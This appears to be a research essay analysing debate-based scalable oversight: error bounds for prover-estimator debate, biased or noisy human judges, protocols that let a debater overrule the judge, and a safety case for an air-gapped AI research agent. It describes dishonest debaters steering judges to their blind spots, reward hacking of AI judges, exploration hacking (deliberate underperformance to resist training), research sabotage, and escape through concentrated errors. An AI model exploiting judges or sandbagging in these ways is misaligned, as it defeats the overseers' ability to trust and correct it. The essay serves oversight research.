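The requirements are strict because the judge's round has weight 1, while an honest prover is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and d = 3, one wrong answer from the judge can be worth as much as the guaranteed payoff from 256 honest debates.

Each further split of a subclaim multiplies the effect of the judge's error rate e by ρ, so it improves the bound only if it also reduces e by more than a factor of ρ. Pearl's condition for game-playing programs was similar.

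Measured error rates are much higher than those in the table. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges reached the wrong verdict in 8.3 to 22.4 per cent of debates, depending on the models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about little-known scientific developments, and debate lowered their error rate from 58.7 to 42.4 per cent. By design, about half of these judges started with a false belief about the topic. Both experiments measured verdicts on whole debates, and a single small subclaim should be easier to judge. But even the lowest of these error rates, 8.3 per cent, is 850 times as high as 1 in 10,240.

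In most comparisons in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, at least 70 per cent of the judges' errors were approvals of a wrong answer. When Alice writes the argument in doubly-efficient debate, wrongful rejections do little harm. In prover-estimator debate, both kinds of error matter because Alice can bet in either direction. If the judge will reject a sound study, a dishonest Alice says Bob's estimate is too high.

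### How much of the factor is real

A sharper proof might tolerate more errors, but not many more. Suppose again that 66 of 99 studies are in favour at each of three levels, so ρ is about 4, and that the right answer to the main question is yes. Suppose also that the judge is wrong on 1.7 per cent of the bottom subclaims, and neither debater can predict which.

Bob can now deny the main claim at no cost. He says that it is certainly false because 17 of the 66 favourable subclaims are false, and picks the 17 at random. This makes each of them false with probability 17/66, or about 26 per cent. He does the same at the next two levels, and the error shrinks each time:

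- 26 per cent at the first level,
- 6.6 per cent at the second,
- 1.7 per cent at the third.

Bob's estimates are all consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the splits. In the last round he gives the subclaim a 98.3 per cent chance of a yes, which is exactly how often the judge says yes to a true subclaim, so Alice earns nothing there either. If she had answered no, Bob could have defended yes just as easily. Her payoff is therefore zero whichever answer she gives, and training does not favour the right one.

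Suppose this happens on 5 per cent of main questions, and the judge is perfect on the rest. Her overall error rate is then 1.7 per cent of 5 per cent, or about 1 in 1,170, and all of the affected answers could be wrong. So for arguments of this shape, the judge's error rate that adds 5 percentage points is between 1 in 10,240 and 1 in 1,170.

The errors in this example could be pure noise. In the 2018 protocol, noise at this rate would make an honest side that plays well lose at most 1.7 per cent of its debates. In prover-estimator debate, it can remove the whole incentive for honesty. This can happen even though a full run of M would be right, since scattered errors of 1.7 per cent would almost never overturn a majority with 66 studies in favour. If the errors are noise, taking a majority vote over repeated answers to each question solves this problem. Fifteen answers reduce an error rate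 of 10 per cent to about 1 in 30,000.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained debaters with 1 to 8 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, using a version of this protocol with an imperfect judge. Larger AI models served as the judge, checking each final subclaim several times and taking a majority vote. The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero.

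Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how gradient-based training works, and not just to scale. Their experiment can't establish this, because the debaters were so weak that they might have failed even with a perfect judge. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator often guessed close to 50 per cent even when it was given the passage. Still, the numbers above support Guan and Hou's advice for the next attempt, which is to start with subclaims that a program can check, measure how consistent the judge is, and train only once the judge's answers are stable.

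### The debaters choose what the judge sees

The error rate e refers to the questions that reach the judge in the last round, and both debaters influence which ones do.

A dishonest prover has the most control, because she writes the subclaims and picks the path through them. Suppose caffeine doesn't improve learning, but Alice, the prover, claims that it does. She knows that the judge often fails to notice when a study reports only its best subgroup, so she leads the debate to such a study. Bob, the estimator, gives the study a 10 per cent chance of being sound, Alice says "too low", and the judge rules that it is sound. Alice's reward is 0.9. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, if she succeeds like this in one debate out of 230 and averages zero in the others, she does as well as she would by being honest.

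A dishonest estimator can lead an honest prover to a subclaim the judge gets wrong, even though the estimator can't choose the path. In the completeness proof, Alice always pursues the subclaim where Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth. The three-level example with 66 of 99 studies in favour has 66³, or 287,496, favourable bottom subclaims. If the judge wrongly rejects one of them, Bob can state the correct probability everywhere except along the path to that subclaim, where he says 99 per cent instead of 100. Alice follows the error down and says "too low". The judge rejects the subclaim, so Alice loses 0.99, while she gains less than 0.01 from all the other rounds together.

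If Bob can find a blind spot like this on about one main question in 250, the honest strategy earns nothing on average. Alice could avoid this by predicting the judge's mistake and choosing another subclaim, but she would then need to know what people will say as well as what is true.

Both examples affect where a developer would have to measure e. Irving suggests taking the last-round questions from the trained debaters. That gives the error rate for that pair, but the derivation uses the rates for two other pairs, and training may never produce either. Step 2 pairs the trained Alice with the estimator from the soundness proof, which nobody can construct. Step 3 pairs an honest prover with her most damaging opponent.

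So e, averaged over main questions, has to stay within the bound for every prover and estimator that the theorem permits. This requirement is weaker than worst-case correctness, since the judge may have blind spots if they matter for few enough main questions, or if no permitted debater can steer towards them often. But a low error rate in the finished system's debates doesn't show that the bound holds for every permitted debater.

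People's error rates change with the debaters' behaviour. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some versions, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early anchor for the judge's opinion. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Moving one of these tactics from the true side to the false side therefore lowers the judges' accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

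That figure can't stand in for e. The judges read six turns about a whole case, none of the four devices had a statistically significant effect by itself, and Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. Training would select a debater's tactics in a similar way, though, because training reinforces whatever wins. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post from August 2026, observes that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task, and reports that training with an opponent can reduce this problem. Carro and colleagues cite a mathematics experiment in which training by debate raised accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

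### An estimator who predicts the judge

Bob may learn to predict the judge's mistakes. If he knows that she passes studies that hide a subgroup search, he can give those studies a high probability, and Alice gains nothing by leading the debate to them.

The theorem supports this. Its proof never relies on O's answers being true, so we can replace O with H throughout. There is then an estimator of limited size whose estimates Alice can't tell apart from the judge's answers. This requires Bob to know what Alice knows about the judge. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says the protocol needs such a condition in general. He thinks it should hold if the two debaters are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning, and that it fails if Alice is much stronger than Bob.

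But when Bob predicts the judge, he also changes what Alice learns to answer. Suppose 45 of 99 studies are sound and find an improvement, so the right answer is no. The judge passes these and 21 flawed studies, 66 in total. With a single split and ρ = 4, the weights are 1/16 for the initial reward, 1/4 for the split and 1 for the judge's round.

If Bob gives each of the 21 flawed studies its true probability of zero, Alice picks one, says "too low" and earns a full point. If he instead predicts the judge's answers, his estimates for the studies imply a yes to the main question. He would lose 1/4 for contradicting them with a no, so he says yes. Alice then earns 1/16 if she also says yes and nothing if she gives the right answer.

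The debate has converged on M(H), the conclusion that the mistaken judge's answers imply. If provability and stability hold for H's answers, Theorem 6.2 says that Alice disagrees with M(H) on fewer than a share 5ε of main questions. Her share of wrong answers is then at most

5ε + P_{x∼μ}[M(H) ≠ M(O∗)].

This bound doesn't have the factor ρ^(d+1), so it can be much better than the earlier one. But it includes the share of main questions on which the whole procedure goes wrong with human answers, and measuring that share directly would mean running M in full.

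Alice's average payoff doesn't reveal the problem, because it now measures agreement with M(H). If Alice makes the same mistake about caffeine as the judge, she earns exactly what a truthful Alice would earn from an ideal judge.

### When the judge's answers don't fit together

In the same comments, Charlie Steiner raised a further objection by imagining judges who find claims with a positive tone probable and claims with a negative tone improbable. Bob could try to predict their answers, but those answers might not be consistent, so Alice could catch him either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself.

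The objection applies to the corrected protocol too. Suppose the claim is that caffeine helps students learn. Alice can support it with "students who drank coffee improved", or undermine it with "students who drank decaffeinated coffee improved just as much". A judge who likes good news says yes to both. Bob must state his probability for the claim before he sees which statement Alice will use. If his probability is below one half, she uses the first statement and says "too low". Otherwise she uses the second and says "too high".

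Bob does best by saying 50 per cent, but he still loses half a point times the weight of that split. At the last split, with ρ = 4, Alice earns 1/8. In a debate with three splits, that is 32 times the honest prover's payoff, and she earns it whether or not her answer to the main question was right.

Alice couldn't do this with an ideal judge, because a claim has the same right answer however she splits it. The soundness proof relies on this when it replaces the result of a split with the right answer to the claim. So we can put H in O's place only if H's answers also lead to the same conclusion however Alice splits a claim. A judge can fail this condition even if each answer seems reasonable by itself.

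Irving replied with the same two questions as in his post on systematic errors. The first is whether the full procedure is safe, this time even with the small changes that training might introduce. The second is whether debate finds the procedure's result. He wrote that systematic human bias can make the full procedure unsafe before the second question arises.

That describes the judge who passes 21 flawed studies, where the debate works as intended but M(H) is wrong. Steiner's judge also causes trouble for the second question, because the conclusion from her answers depends on how Alice splits the claim, so training has no single M(H) to find. Irving called systematic bias a big issue, especially because many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research. He also thought a protocol might do some of M's work if its rules could withstand certain kinds of systematic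 error.

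## Judges who are wrong on a small share of questions: protocols and repairs

Irving starts from a procedure N, such as the list of 400 ingredients, that would be safe if people made no errors or only random ones. Developers also expect systematic errors and don't know where they are, but they can adopt Irving's assumption G, that H is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. A better debate protocol, or a sturdier procedure M built from N, then has to be safe whenever G is true. The protocol can do some of what M would otherwise do, for example by letting Bob overrule the judge. If developers do know where some errors are, they can hopefully deal with those separately, such as by telling the judge that marzipan contains almonds.

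### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob begins by choosing a classifier R, a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible question. If the judge is asked a question to which R assigns 1, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. The only restriction is that R may assign 1 to at most a share ε of the questions drawn from the distribution μ.

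Suppose the judge mistakes marzipan for sugar, and Alice defends a menu with a marzipan cake. Bob can choose an R that picks out the question about marzipan and answer it himself, so Alice loses. If G is true, he can do this for every error at once, because the judge's errors together make up at most a share ε of the questions. He replaces the wrong answers with the ideal ones and argues as if before an ideal judge, so Alice can't win with a false claim.

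But Bob can also use this power dishonestly. If the menu is safe, he can pick the question about flour and declare that flour contains nuts. According to Irving, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument robust to a share ε of errors, wherever Bob puts them.

The judge may already be wrong on a share ε of questions, and Bob can spoil the answers to another share ε. To be sure of winning with a true claim, an honest Alice therefore needs an argument whose conclusion would still hold despite errors in a share 2ε of the ideal answers.

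The menu as it stands has no such argument, because one changed answer is enough to get it rejected. M could ask several questions about each ingredient and take the majority answer. If the judge can be wrong on five questions and Bob may change five more answers, all ten wrong answers could be about the flour, so M needs 21 questions per ingredient, or 8,400 in all.

But if ε is a share of M's own questions, asking more of them also lets Bob change more answers. If M asks m questions about each of 400 ingredients, Bob may change 400mε answers, and he needs to change about m/2 of them to make M wrong about one ingredient. He therefore succeeds once ε reaches 1/800, however many questions M asks. The judge's own errors lower this limit to 1/1,600. A conclusion that needs only a majority tolerates a much larger ε. For the buffet in which 700 of 1,000 dishes are free of nuts, ε can be almost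 10 per cent.

Under this rule, Alice can lose even if her claim is true. A developer could hold two debates, with Alice defending "the menu is safe" in one and "the menu contains nuts" in the other. If G is true, she can win at most one. If she loses both, a small number of possible errors could decide the answer either way, and the system should report the answer as unknown.

### A frozen copy of Bob

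Bob can't write R down. If questions can be 300 bits long, a full table of R has 2^300 entries. Irving gets around this by using a saved copy of Bob as the classifier, much as cross-examination uses saved copies of the debaters:

1. The debaters receive the main question x.
2. The protocol saves a copy of Bob in his current state. Irving calls this copy Cliff.
3. To find out R(y), the protocol asks Cliff whether he rejects the question y. It resets him after every answer, so that one answer can't influence the next.
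4. The protocol draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many of them.
5. Alice and Bob hold the debate. If a question reaches the judge and Cliff rejects it, Bob may set the answer.

Alice and Bob both continue from the point where the protocol made the copy, so both can predict which questions Cliff will reject. Alice can then avoid basing her argument on those questions. The check in step 4 takes no human time, since only Cliff answers. The protocol needs roughly 16,000 questions to distinguish a rejection rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

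However, Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance. In the caffeine debate, the protocol copies Bob before Alice has presented a plan. By then, Cliff must already be able to say which judgements about studies, exams and subgroups people will get wrong, and which of those are worth using part of his allowance on.

Irving considers building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree of subclaims, but doesn't see how to do it. The protocol would have to divide the error allowance among the branches, and different branches can lead to the same question. For example, whether almonds are nuts may come up in the branches about the cake, the salad and the ice cream. If each branch counts that question separately, a single error counts against the allowance three times. If the protocol counts it only once, it has to fix one answer for all the branches before anyone knows which of them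 will need it.

Limiting the debaters' computing power causes a further difficulty, because Bob can then pick out only sets of questions that have an efficient description, rather than any set. "Anything made with almond paste" is an efficient description, but a million unrelated mistakes may not have one. Irving suspects, without confidence, that something meaningful would still hold. Prover-estimator debate does limit the debaters' computing power, but nobody appears to have combined it with Bob's power to overrule the judge.

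### A share of which questions?

So far μ could be any distribution, and Bob's power depends on which one it is. Suppose people ordinarily face a million different questions, all equally likely, and a debate uses 100 of them.

| ε is a share of | ε | Answers Bob may overwrite | Of this debate's 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a million ordinary questions | 0.1% | 1,000 | all 100 |
| the questions in 10,000 debates, with 100 in each | 5% | 50,000 | all 100 |
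| this debate's 100 questions | 5% | 5 | 5 |

With ordinary questions, an error rate of 0.1 per cent lets Bob change 1,000 of the million answers, which is more than enough to overwrite all 100 answers in the debate. Alice then never wins, even when her claim is true. The protocol is still sound, because soundness requires only that she never win with a false claim. To restrict Bob to five of the 100 answers, ε would have to be five in a million, and G would then require the judge to be wrong on no more than five of the million questions.

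If ε refers to the debate's own 100 questions, Alice can win with an argument that survives ten errors, five of them the judge's and five Bob's. The assumption about the judge is then much harder to satisfy, because the judge has to be right on 95 of 100 questions that skilled opponents selected. Developers can observe those questions, but the overruling rule changes which arguments win, and so which questions the debaters bring to the judge. Developers would have to keep updating μ during training, and the debaters would adapt to each update.

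The middle row shows that a distribution taken from real debates isn't enough by itself. If developers pool the questions from 10,000 debates, Bob can use his whole allowance on one debate, since the protocol makes the copy after he has seen x. So either ε must apply within each debate, or Bob must choose R before he learns the main question.

### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments on Irving's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. Dai pointed out that many of the questions we would want people to answer have no known right answers to compare theirs with.

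Irving suggested two ways to estimate or set ε. In some cases, developers can compare ordinary answers with more accurate ones obtained using more resources, for instance by having a team of experts spend a long time on a question that one person normally answers quickly. If developers also know μ, which Irving called hard, they can learn something about ε from the comparison. Alternatively, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing", but expected that developers would have to set many safety parameters this way.

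The second method finds the largest error rate that the task can tolerate, but doesn't establish whether the judge meets it. If useful work stops once ε goes above 3 per cent and people are wrong on 5 per cent of the questions, the developer will choose an ε for which G is false. A larger ε is still safer, because it covers more of the judges that the developer might have.

In Dai's other objection, the human judge is replaced with a halting oracle, an imaginary black box that answers whether any program will ever stop. The main question is whether a program T stops, and ε is a share of all possible programs. If Alice can't prove the answer herself, she has to rely on the oracle. Bob can then overwrite all of the oracle's answers that bear on T, because they concern a tiny share of all programs.

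Asking about T in other ways doesn't help Alice. Suppose T is 40 bits long and μ covers all programs of 100 bits. She can add 60 bits of code that never runs and ask about any of the resulting 2^60 programs, each of which stops if and only if T does. Together they make up only about one program in a trillion, so with ε at 0.1 per cent Bob can overwrite every answer. She could win a majority vote among the padded versions only if T were at most eight bits long.

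Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was. It fits some of the caterer's questions quite well. Whether a supplier's flour contains traces of nuts is connected to almost nothing else people know, so Bob can overwrite everything relevant to it with few changes. A claim is safer if it draws on evidence from many places, as long as that evidence makes up more than a small share of μ.

Dai also asked whether Bob picks the classifier after seeing the main question. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set ε, but in the version with Cliff, Bob does pick it afterwards. Alice would do better if Bob had to choose R before he learned T. If T were a random program, he could then block her on only 0.1 per cent of the programs by overwriting the direct answer.

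After the reversal, Bob has a single allowance for all main questions. He might win more debates by using it to defeat true claims than by using it to correct the judge on false ones. Some false claims that depend on the judge's errors would then succeed, and the guarantee would apply to totals rather than to each question.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a theory of human error needs to be much more complex. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or under stress, and these mistakes are mostly random, while manipulation can produce directed, predictable errors. G treats all these errors alike. With a better model of the judge, a developer could give Bob more freedom to overrule answers that a debater had worked hard to influence, and less on routine ones.

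### Repairing a faulty calculator

Bob's allowance lets a debate tolerate errors in the judge's answers but doesn't remove them. In some areas of mathematics, such errors can be removed. Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, and also Richard Lipton, developed methods called self-correction, which use a program that is right on most inputs to get the right answer on every input, with high probability.

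The simplest case is a linear function, which means that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. Let f(x) be the remainder when 37x is divided by 101. Suppose a calculator for f is wrong on five of the 101 possible inputs, and one of these is 20. The right answer is 33, but the calculator gives 34 every time. Instead of asking for f(20), we can pick a random number r and use

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

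If r is 31, we ask for f(51), which is 69, and f(31), which is 36. The difference is 33.

Each of the two inputs, taken by itself, is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers. The calculator is wrong on about 5 per cent of them, so the chance that it gets one or both inputs wrong is at most about 10 per cent. If we repeat this with 11 independent values of r, the most common result is wrong at most about 0.03 per cent of the time. The repair takes 22 questions instead of one.

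In *Lecture 12*, notes from an MIT course, Rubinfeld and Rawangwong (2026) prove a version for any program that is right on at least 7/8 of inputs. Each try then succeeds with probability at least 3/4, and the number of tries grows only logarithmically as the allowed failure probability shrinks. They also show that a program can agree with at most one linear function on more than three quarters of inputs, so the function the repair recovers is unique.

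In the terms used for judges, self-correction turns systematic error into noise. If we ask the calculator about 20 directly, it makes the same mistake every time. Each new random r changes the inputs we ask about, so repeated attempts no longer all make the same mistake. Even a debater who knew every fault in the calculator couldn't exploit them if he had no influence over r.

Dai's worry about missing ground truth has a partial answer. We can test a calculator without knowing any right answers by picking random x and y and checking whether its answers satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). Rubinfeld and Rawangwong state that if a share δ < 2/9 of these tests fail, the calculator agrees with some linear function on all but a share δ of inputs. The guarantee stops at 2/9. Their notes include an example by Don Coppersmith of a function that passes 7/9 of the tests but agrees with the nearest linear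 function on only a third of inputs.

A calculator that always multiplied by 38 instead of 37 would pass the test every time, so passing doesn't show that a calculator computes the right linear function.

Self-correction also works for polynomials, but it tolerates less error as the degree rises. For a polynomial of degree d, each try combines d + 1 answers, so with degree 10 a try can fail up to 11 times as often as the calculator does. For this bound to guarantee that each try is more likely right than wrong, the calculator must be wrong on fewer than one input in 22.

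Such functions can represent very hard problems. Trevisan and Vadhan give a self-correctable problem that is PSPACE-complete, meaning that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it. A program that is right on most inputs to their problem could therefore help settle any question in PSPACE. This doesn't let us repair the caterer's judge, because the judge would have to be right about most inputs to the translated problem, and those look nothing like questions about food.

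### Debates with a margin for error

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proves that, for any problem in PSPACE, two debaters can use a format that lets a judge determine the winner with near certainty by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the debate is. The judge chooses which bits to read by flipping a number of coins proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input.

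The cross-examined circuit also let the judge read very little, but a single misjudged gate could decide the debate. Condon and colleagues avoid this by making the debaters write their moves in an error-correcting code, which spreads each fact over much of the text.

One of the codes in their construction works as follows. Suppose Alice wants to report which of three ingredients contain nuts: almond flour, butter and marzipan. There are eight possible lists of these ingredients, including the empty list. For each list, she writes 1 if the number of ingredients with nuts is odd and 0 if it is even. To misreport only the marzipan, she has to change the entries for the four lists that include it. With any number of ingredients, misreporting one changes half of the entries.

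The code is very long, since 400 ingredients would require 2^400 entries. To keep the length manageable, Condon and colleagues first express each move as the values of a polynomial, then apply the code only to the individual values.

At the end of the debate, Alice adds a proof that an ordinary judge would have ruled for her on the decoded moves, or that Bob encoded some of his moves badly. The voter spot-checks this proof together with the debate. If Alice's claim is true, she can make every check succeed. If it is false, Bob can limit the probability that a check succeeds to at most one half, and repeating the checks reduces the probability that they all succeed.

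Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* gives a different construction with such a margin. If the claim is false, Bob can force the transcript to differ from every acceptable transcript in at least a fixed share of its bits. Drucker calls such a debate stable, a different property from the stability ρ of an argument in prover-estimator debate. To get this margin, the debaters use Braverman and Rao's method for holding a conversation over a bad connection, which works even if an adversary corrupts almost an eighth of the bits. Earlier constructions got a similar margin by having each debater repeat all the previous moves at every turn. Drucker's debate is much shorter, with a length only slightly greater than the size of the circuit that would judge the original debate.

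This margin can protect against some of the judge's mistakes as well as the debaters' lies. Suppose a transcript for a false claim differs from every acceptable one in at least 10 per cent of its positions, and the judge always misreads the same 1 per cent of positions. The version she reads still differs from every acceptable one in at least 9 per cent of positions, so her misreadings can't make it look acceptable.

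The judge's errors can make a true claim look faulty. Suppose 1 per cent of the positions in an honest transcript are wrong, and each check reads ten positions, with every position equally likely to be among them. The transcript then fails up to 10 per cent of the checks. The judge would have to allow some failures and make enough checks to distinguish true claims from false ones, which is possible if false claims fail clearly more than 10 per cent of the checks.

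### Why this doesn't work for a black box

These are all errors in reading the text or doing arithmetic. The code doesn't protect the judge from a false belief about marzipan, because that belief affects O's answers, and the methods behind the code can't access how O produces them.

These methods turn a computation into polynomials. For example, a gate that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1 can be written as x · y. This formula also has a value when x is 5 and y is 3, inputs the circuit never receives. The extra values provide redundancy that exposes lies, and self-correction of polynomials relies on the same redundancy. A question like "Does marzipan contain nuts?" has no such extension, because a person can't be asked about a weighted sum of marzipan and nutmeg, and no known formula would relate the answer to the one about marzipan.

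Russell and Sundaram (1993) made this failure precise in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*. They gave the debaters and the verifier, who acts as the judge, access to a random oracle, whose answers are independent coin flips. If the verifier may read at most a fixed power of n bits of the debate, such as n² or n³, then with probability 1 the debates can't solve every problem in NP with that oracle, let alone every problem in PSPACE. If the verifier reads the whole debate, then for every oracle the debates solve exactly the problems in PSPACE with that oracle.

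In the proof, Alice claims that at least one string of a given length passes a certain yes-or-no test built from the oracle's answers. On average one string of that length passes, and often none does. The strings are so long that the verifier can't read even one in full, and what she does read can direct her to only a tiny share of the possible strings. If no string passes and we change the oracle so that one randomly chosen string does, the verifier will almost certainly not notice. So she can't reliably distinguish a true claim from a false one.

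In the caterer's case, the judge would be trying to confirm that some ingredient contains nuts without reading its name. Cross-examination still works with a black box because the judge reads the disputed question in full and puts it to O. But her answer to that one question then decides the debate, which leaves no margin for error.

Russell and Sundaram attribute the difference to the algebraic techniques in the original proofs. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow investigates why results on interactive proofs and on program checking, a field close to self-correction, don't carry over to arbitrary oracles. These oracle results rule out a general repair that works without knowing anything about how the answers are related, but a repair for human judgement may still be possible because people's answers are far from random.

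We can give the caterer's questions a linear structure by showing the judge random lists from the 400 ingredients and asking whether the number of ingredients with nuts is odd. The correct answers then form a linear function. To find out whether the marzipan contains nuts, we draw a random list, then make a second list by adding marzipan if it is absent or removing it if it is present. The marzipan contains nuts exactly when the correct answers for the two lists differ. If the judge were wrong on a scattered 5 per cent of lists, the majority result of 11 tries would be wrong 0.03 per cent of the time, as with the calculator.

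But a judge who takes marzipan for sugar is wrong about every list that includes it. Half of all lists do, so a mistake about one ingredient in 400 gives her an error rate of 50 per cent. Her answers are still linear, because they would all be right if marzipan contained no nuts. She therefore passes every test for linearity, and all 11 tries give the same wrong result. Self-correction removes errors that break the pattern of the right answers, but it can miss mistakes that come from a false belief, because these tend to form a pattern of their own.

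### Rephrasing and deliberation

Without algebra, the closest substitute for a random r is rephrasing the question. A random r works because it turns the question into new ones that the program probably answers correctly, and because a fixed rule recovers the original answer from the new answers. A rephrased question has to meet both conditions.

"Is marzipan suitable for someone with a nut allergy?" has the same answer as the original question, but the judge would rely on the same false belief to answer it. Asking what marzipan is made of and whether almonds are nuts may avoid that belief, but combining the two answers is an extra step that a debater can dispute or abuse, as in the argument about the satay sauce.

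The gain depends on how many of the judge's errors are shared across wordings. Suppose the judge has a 10 per cent chance of answering each of 11 versions of a question wrongly. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. If instead a false belief makes the judge wrong on every version in 8 per cent of cases, and the remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 8 per cent of the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* identifies this as a general gap in scalable oversight, and warns that debate and similar protocols may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

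It also matters who writes the versions of a question. Nobody chooses r, so nobody can aim it at the program's faults. But if Alice supplies the 11 wordings, she can pick ones the judge gets wrong, and then drawing at random from her list doesn't help. The protocol could instead draw from a list written before the debate, or let Bob strike out some of her wordings and add his own. Either way, someone has to know which rewordings preserve a question's meaning, and a black-box theorem doesn't supply that information.

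Reliability amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2016, replaces rewordings with several people or AI agents who talk to one another. He designed it for AI agents that fail occasionally, but it applies to judges too. Three judges discuss a question, and each proposes an answer. Each then votes for every proposal they approve of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

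When three judges each have an independent 5 per cent chance of giving a bad answer, the group's error rate depends on how well good judges recognise each other's answers. If two good judges always can, the group gives a bad answer only when at least two judges do, which happens about 0.7 per cent of the time. If judges can't tell good answers from bad ones at all, the choice is random and the error rate stays at 5 per cent. If they can tell well enough that a lone bad answer wins one time in six instead of one time in three, the rate falls to about 3 per cent.

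Two judges who are both right about a yes-or-no question give the same answer. But if the question is how to test whether caffeine improves learning, three good judges may propose three different good plans. Christiano considers an extreme case in which agents pick at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and those with good answers can't recognise each other's. No voting scheme can then bring the failure rate below 1 per cent. He also assumes that the agents have similar abilities, because one who is much cleverer than the others could sway the discussion.

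Reliability amplification handles errors that judges make independently. Like any vote, it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the judges share unless discussion changes their minds, for instance because the only one who has made marzipan points out that it contains almonds.

Christiano treats questions that reliably cause mistakes as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. He suggested splitting each question so that nobody sees all of it. One person would read the recipe and list almonds and sugar. Another would be asked only whether almonds are nuts, and would never see the word "marzipan". Someone who wanted to exploit the false belief about marzipan would then have to mislead people who each see only part of the question. He later added that this kind of splitting can't work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible.

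## When a small rate of wrong answers is acceptable

Under Theorem 6.2 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a trained system can still answer wrongly on nearly a 5ε fraction of questions, and no repair for judge errors in unknown places reduces that fraction to zero. Whether this error rate is acceptable depends on how people use the answers.

Buhl and colleagues work this out for one deployment in their 2025 sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that engineers in nuclear power and aviation use to show that a system is acceptably safe. They imagine a company that does its own AI research with an AI agent slightly better than people at research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question that would take a person a week or two, runs for about twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The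 main danger is research sabotage, such as faked data that lead the company to believe a false result.

The argument has four premises:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. In deployment, the error rate doesn't drift past a somewhat higher limit, ε, because training continues.
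4. At an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues call their lack of evidence for premise 1 a major gap. If the rewards stop rising, the debaters may have found their best strategies, or they may be avoiding some that would earn more reward, which is called exploration hacking. For example, each could keep quiet about flaws in the other's arguments. One proposed test is to freeze Alice, train Bob further against her, and see whether her reward falls. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively, and these models then resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Because the experimenters trained the models to resist, the result shows that exploration hacking is possible, but not how often it would arise by itself.

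### Which human answers have to be good

Premise 2 relies on M, which here is a process that produces every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each path. The agent's outputs must match those of a slightly perturbed M, and for most tasks those outputs must be true.

Buhl and colleagues divide the assumption of good human input into two limits on systematic error, one on how far people's answers differ from reality and one on how far the judge model's answers differ from people's. They don't set a number for either limit, and they list working out how low the error must be as a challenge. Trial debates in mathematics could provide evidence, although people who judge mathematics well may do worse on questions where nobody can check the answer.

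Both limits apply over "the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". This distribution must include more than the queries in finished debates, because M also queries the judge on paths that trained debaters avoid.

Buhl and colleagues leave value judgements out of the agent's work, partly because they expect less moral and emotional bias in AI research. Commenting on the version that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) posted online, Wei Dai objected that debaters might still confront judges with kinds of question the judges had never considered, even during training. A commenter replied that developers could keep retraining the simulated judges too. That would help the simulated judges match human judgements, but those judgements could still be wrong.

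### The same average, scattered or concentrated

Suppose the first three premises hold with ε at 1 in 10,000, and the agent takes 10,000 actions in each run. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a run is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. An error wastes only an afternoon if each action sets up a small experiment that somebody can repeat, but if a single wrong action could let the agent out of the datacentre, the company should expect an escape within the first few runs.

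Buhl and colleagues write Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. The chance of reaching Z in one run depends heavily on how the errors are arranged, even though the average is one error per run in every case below:

| Z | Chance per run if errors are independent | Highest possible chance with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 50% |
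| 5 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 1 in 9 million | 10% |

To reach the last column, the agent makes Z errors in one run out of every Z and none in the others. With n actions per run, the highest possible chance that a run contains Z errors is nε/Z, as long as that is below 1.

This matters for premise 4. Buhl and colleagues consider it straightforward to show that the agent can't take Z bad actions in a run, by calculating the expected number. But if Z is 10, an expected number of 1 is reassuring only if the errors are spread across runs. If the agent can concentrate them, one run in ten may contain 10 errors. Limiting the agent to nε errors in each run would rule this out.

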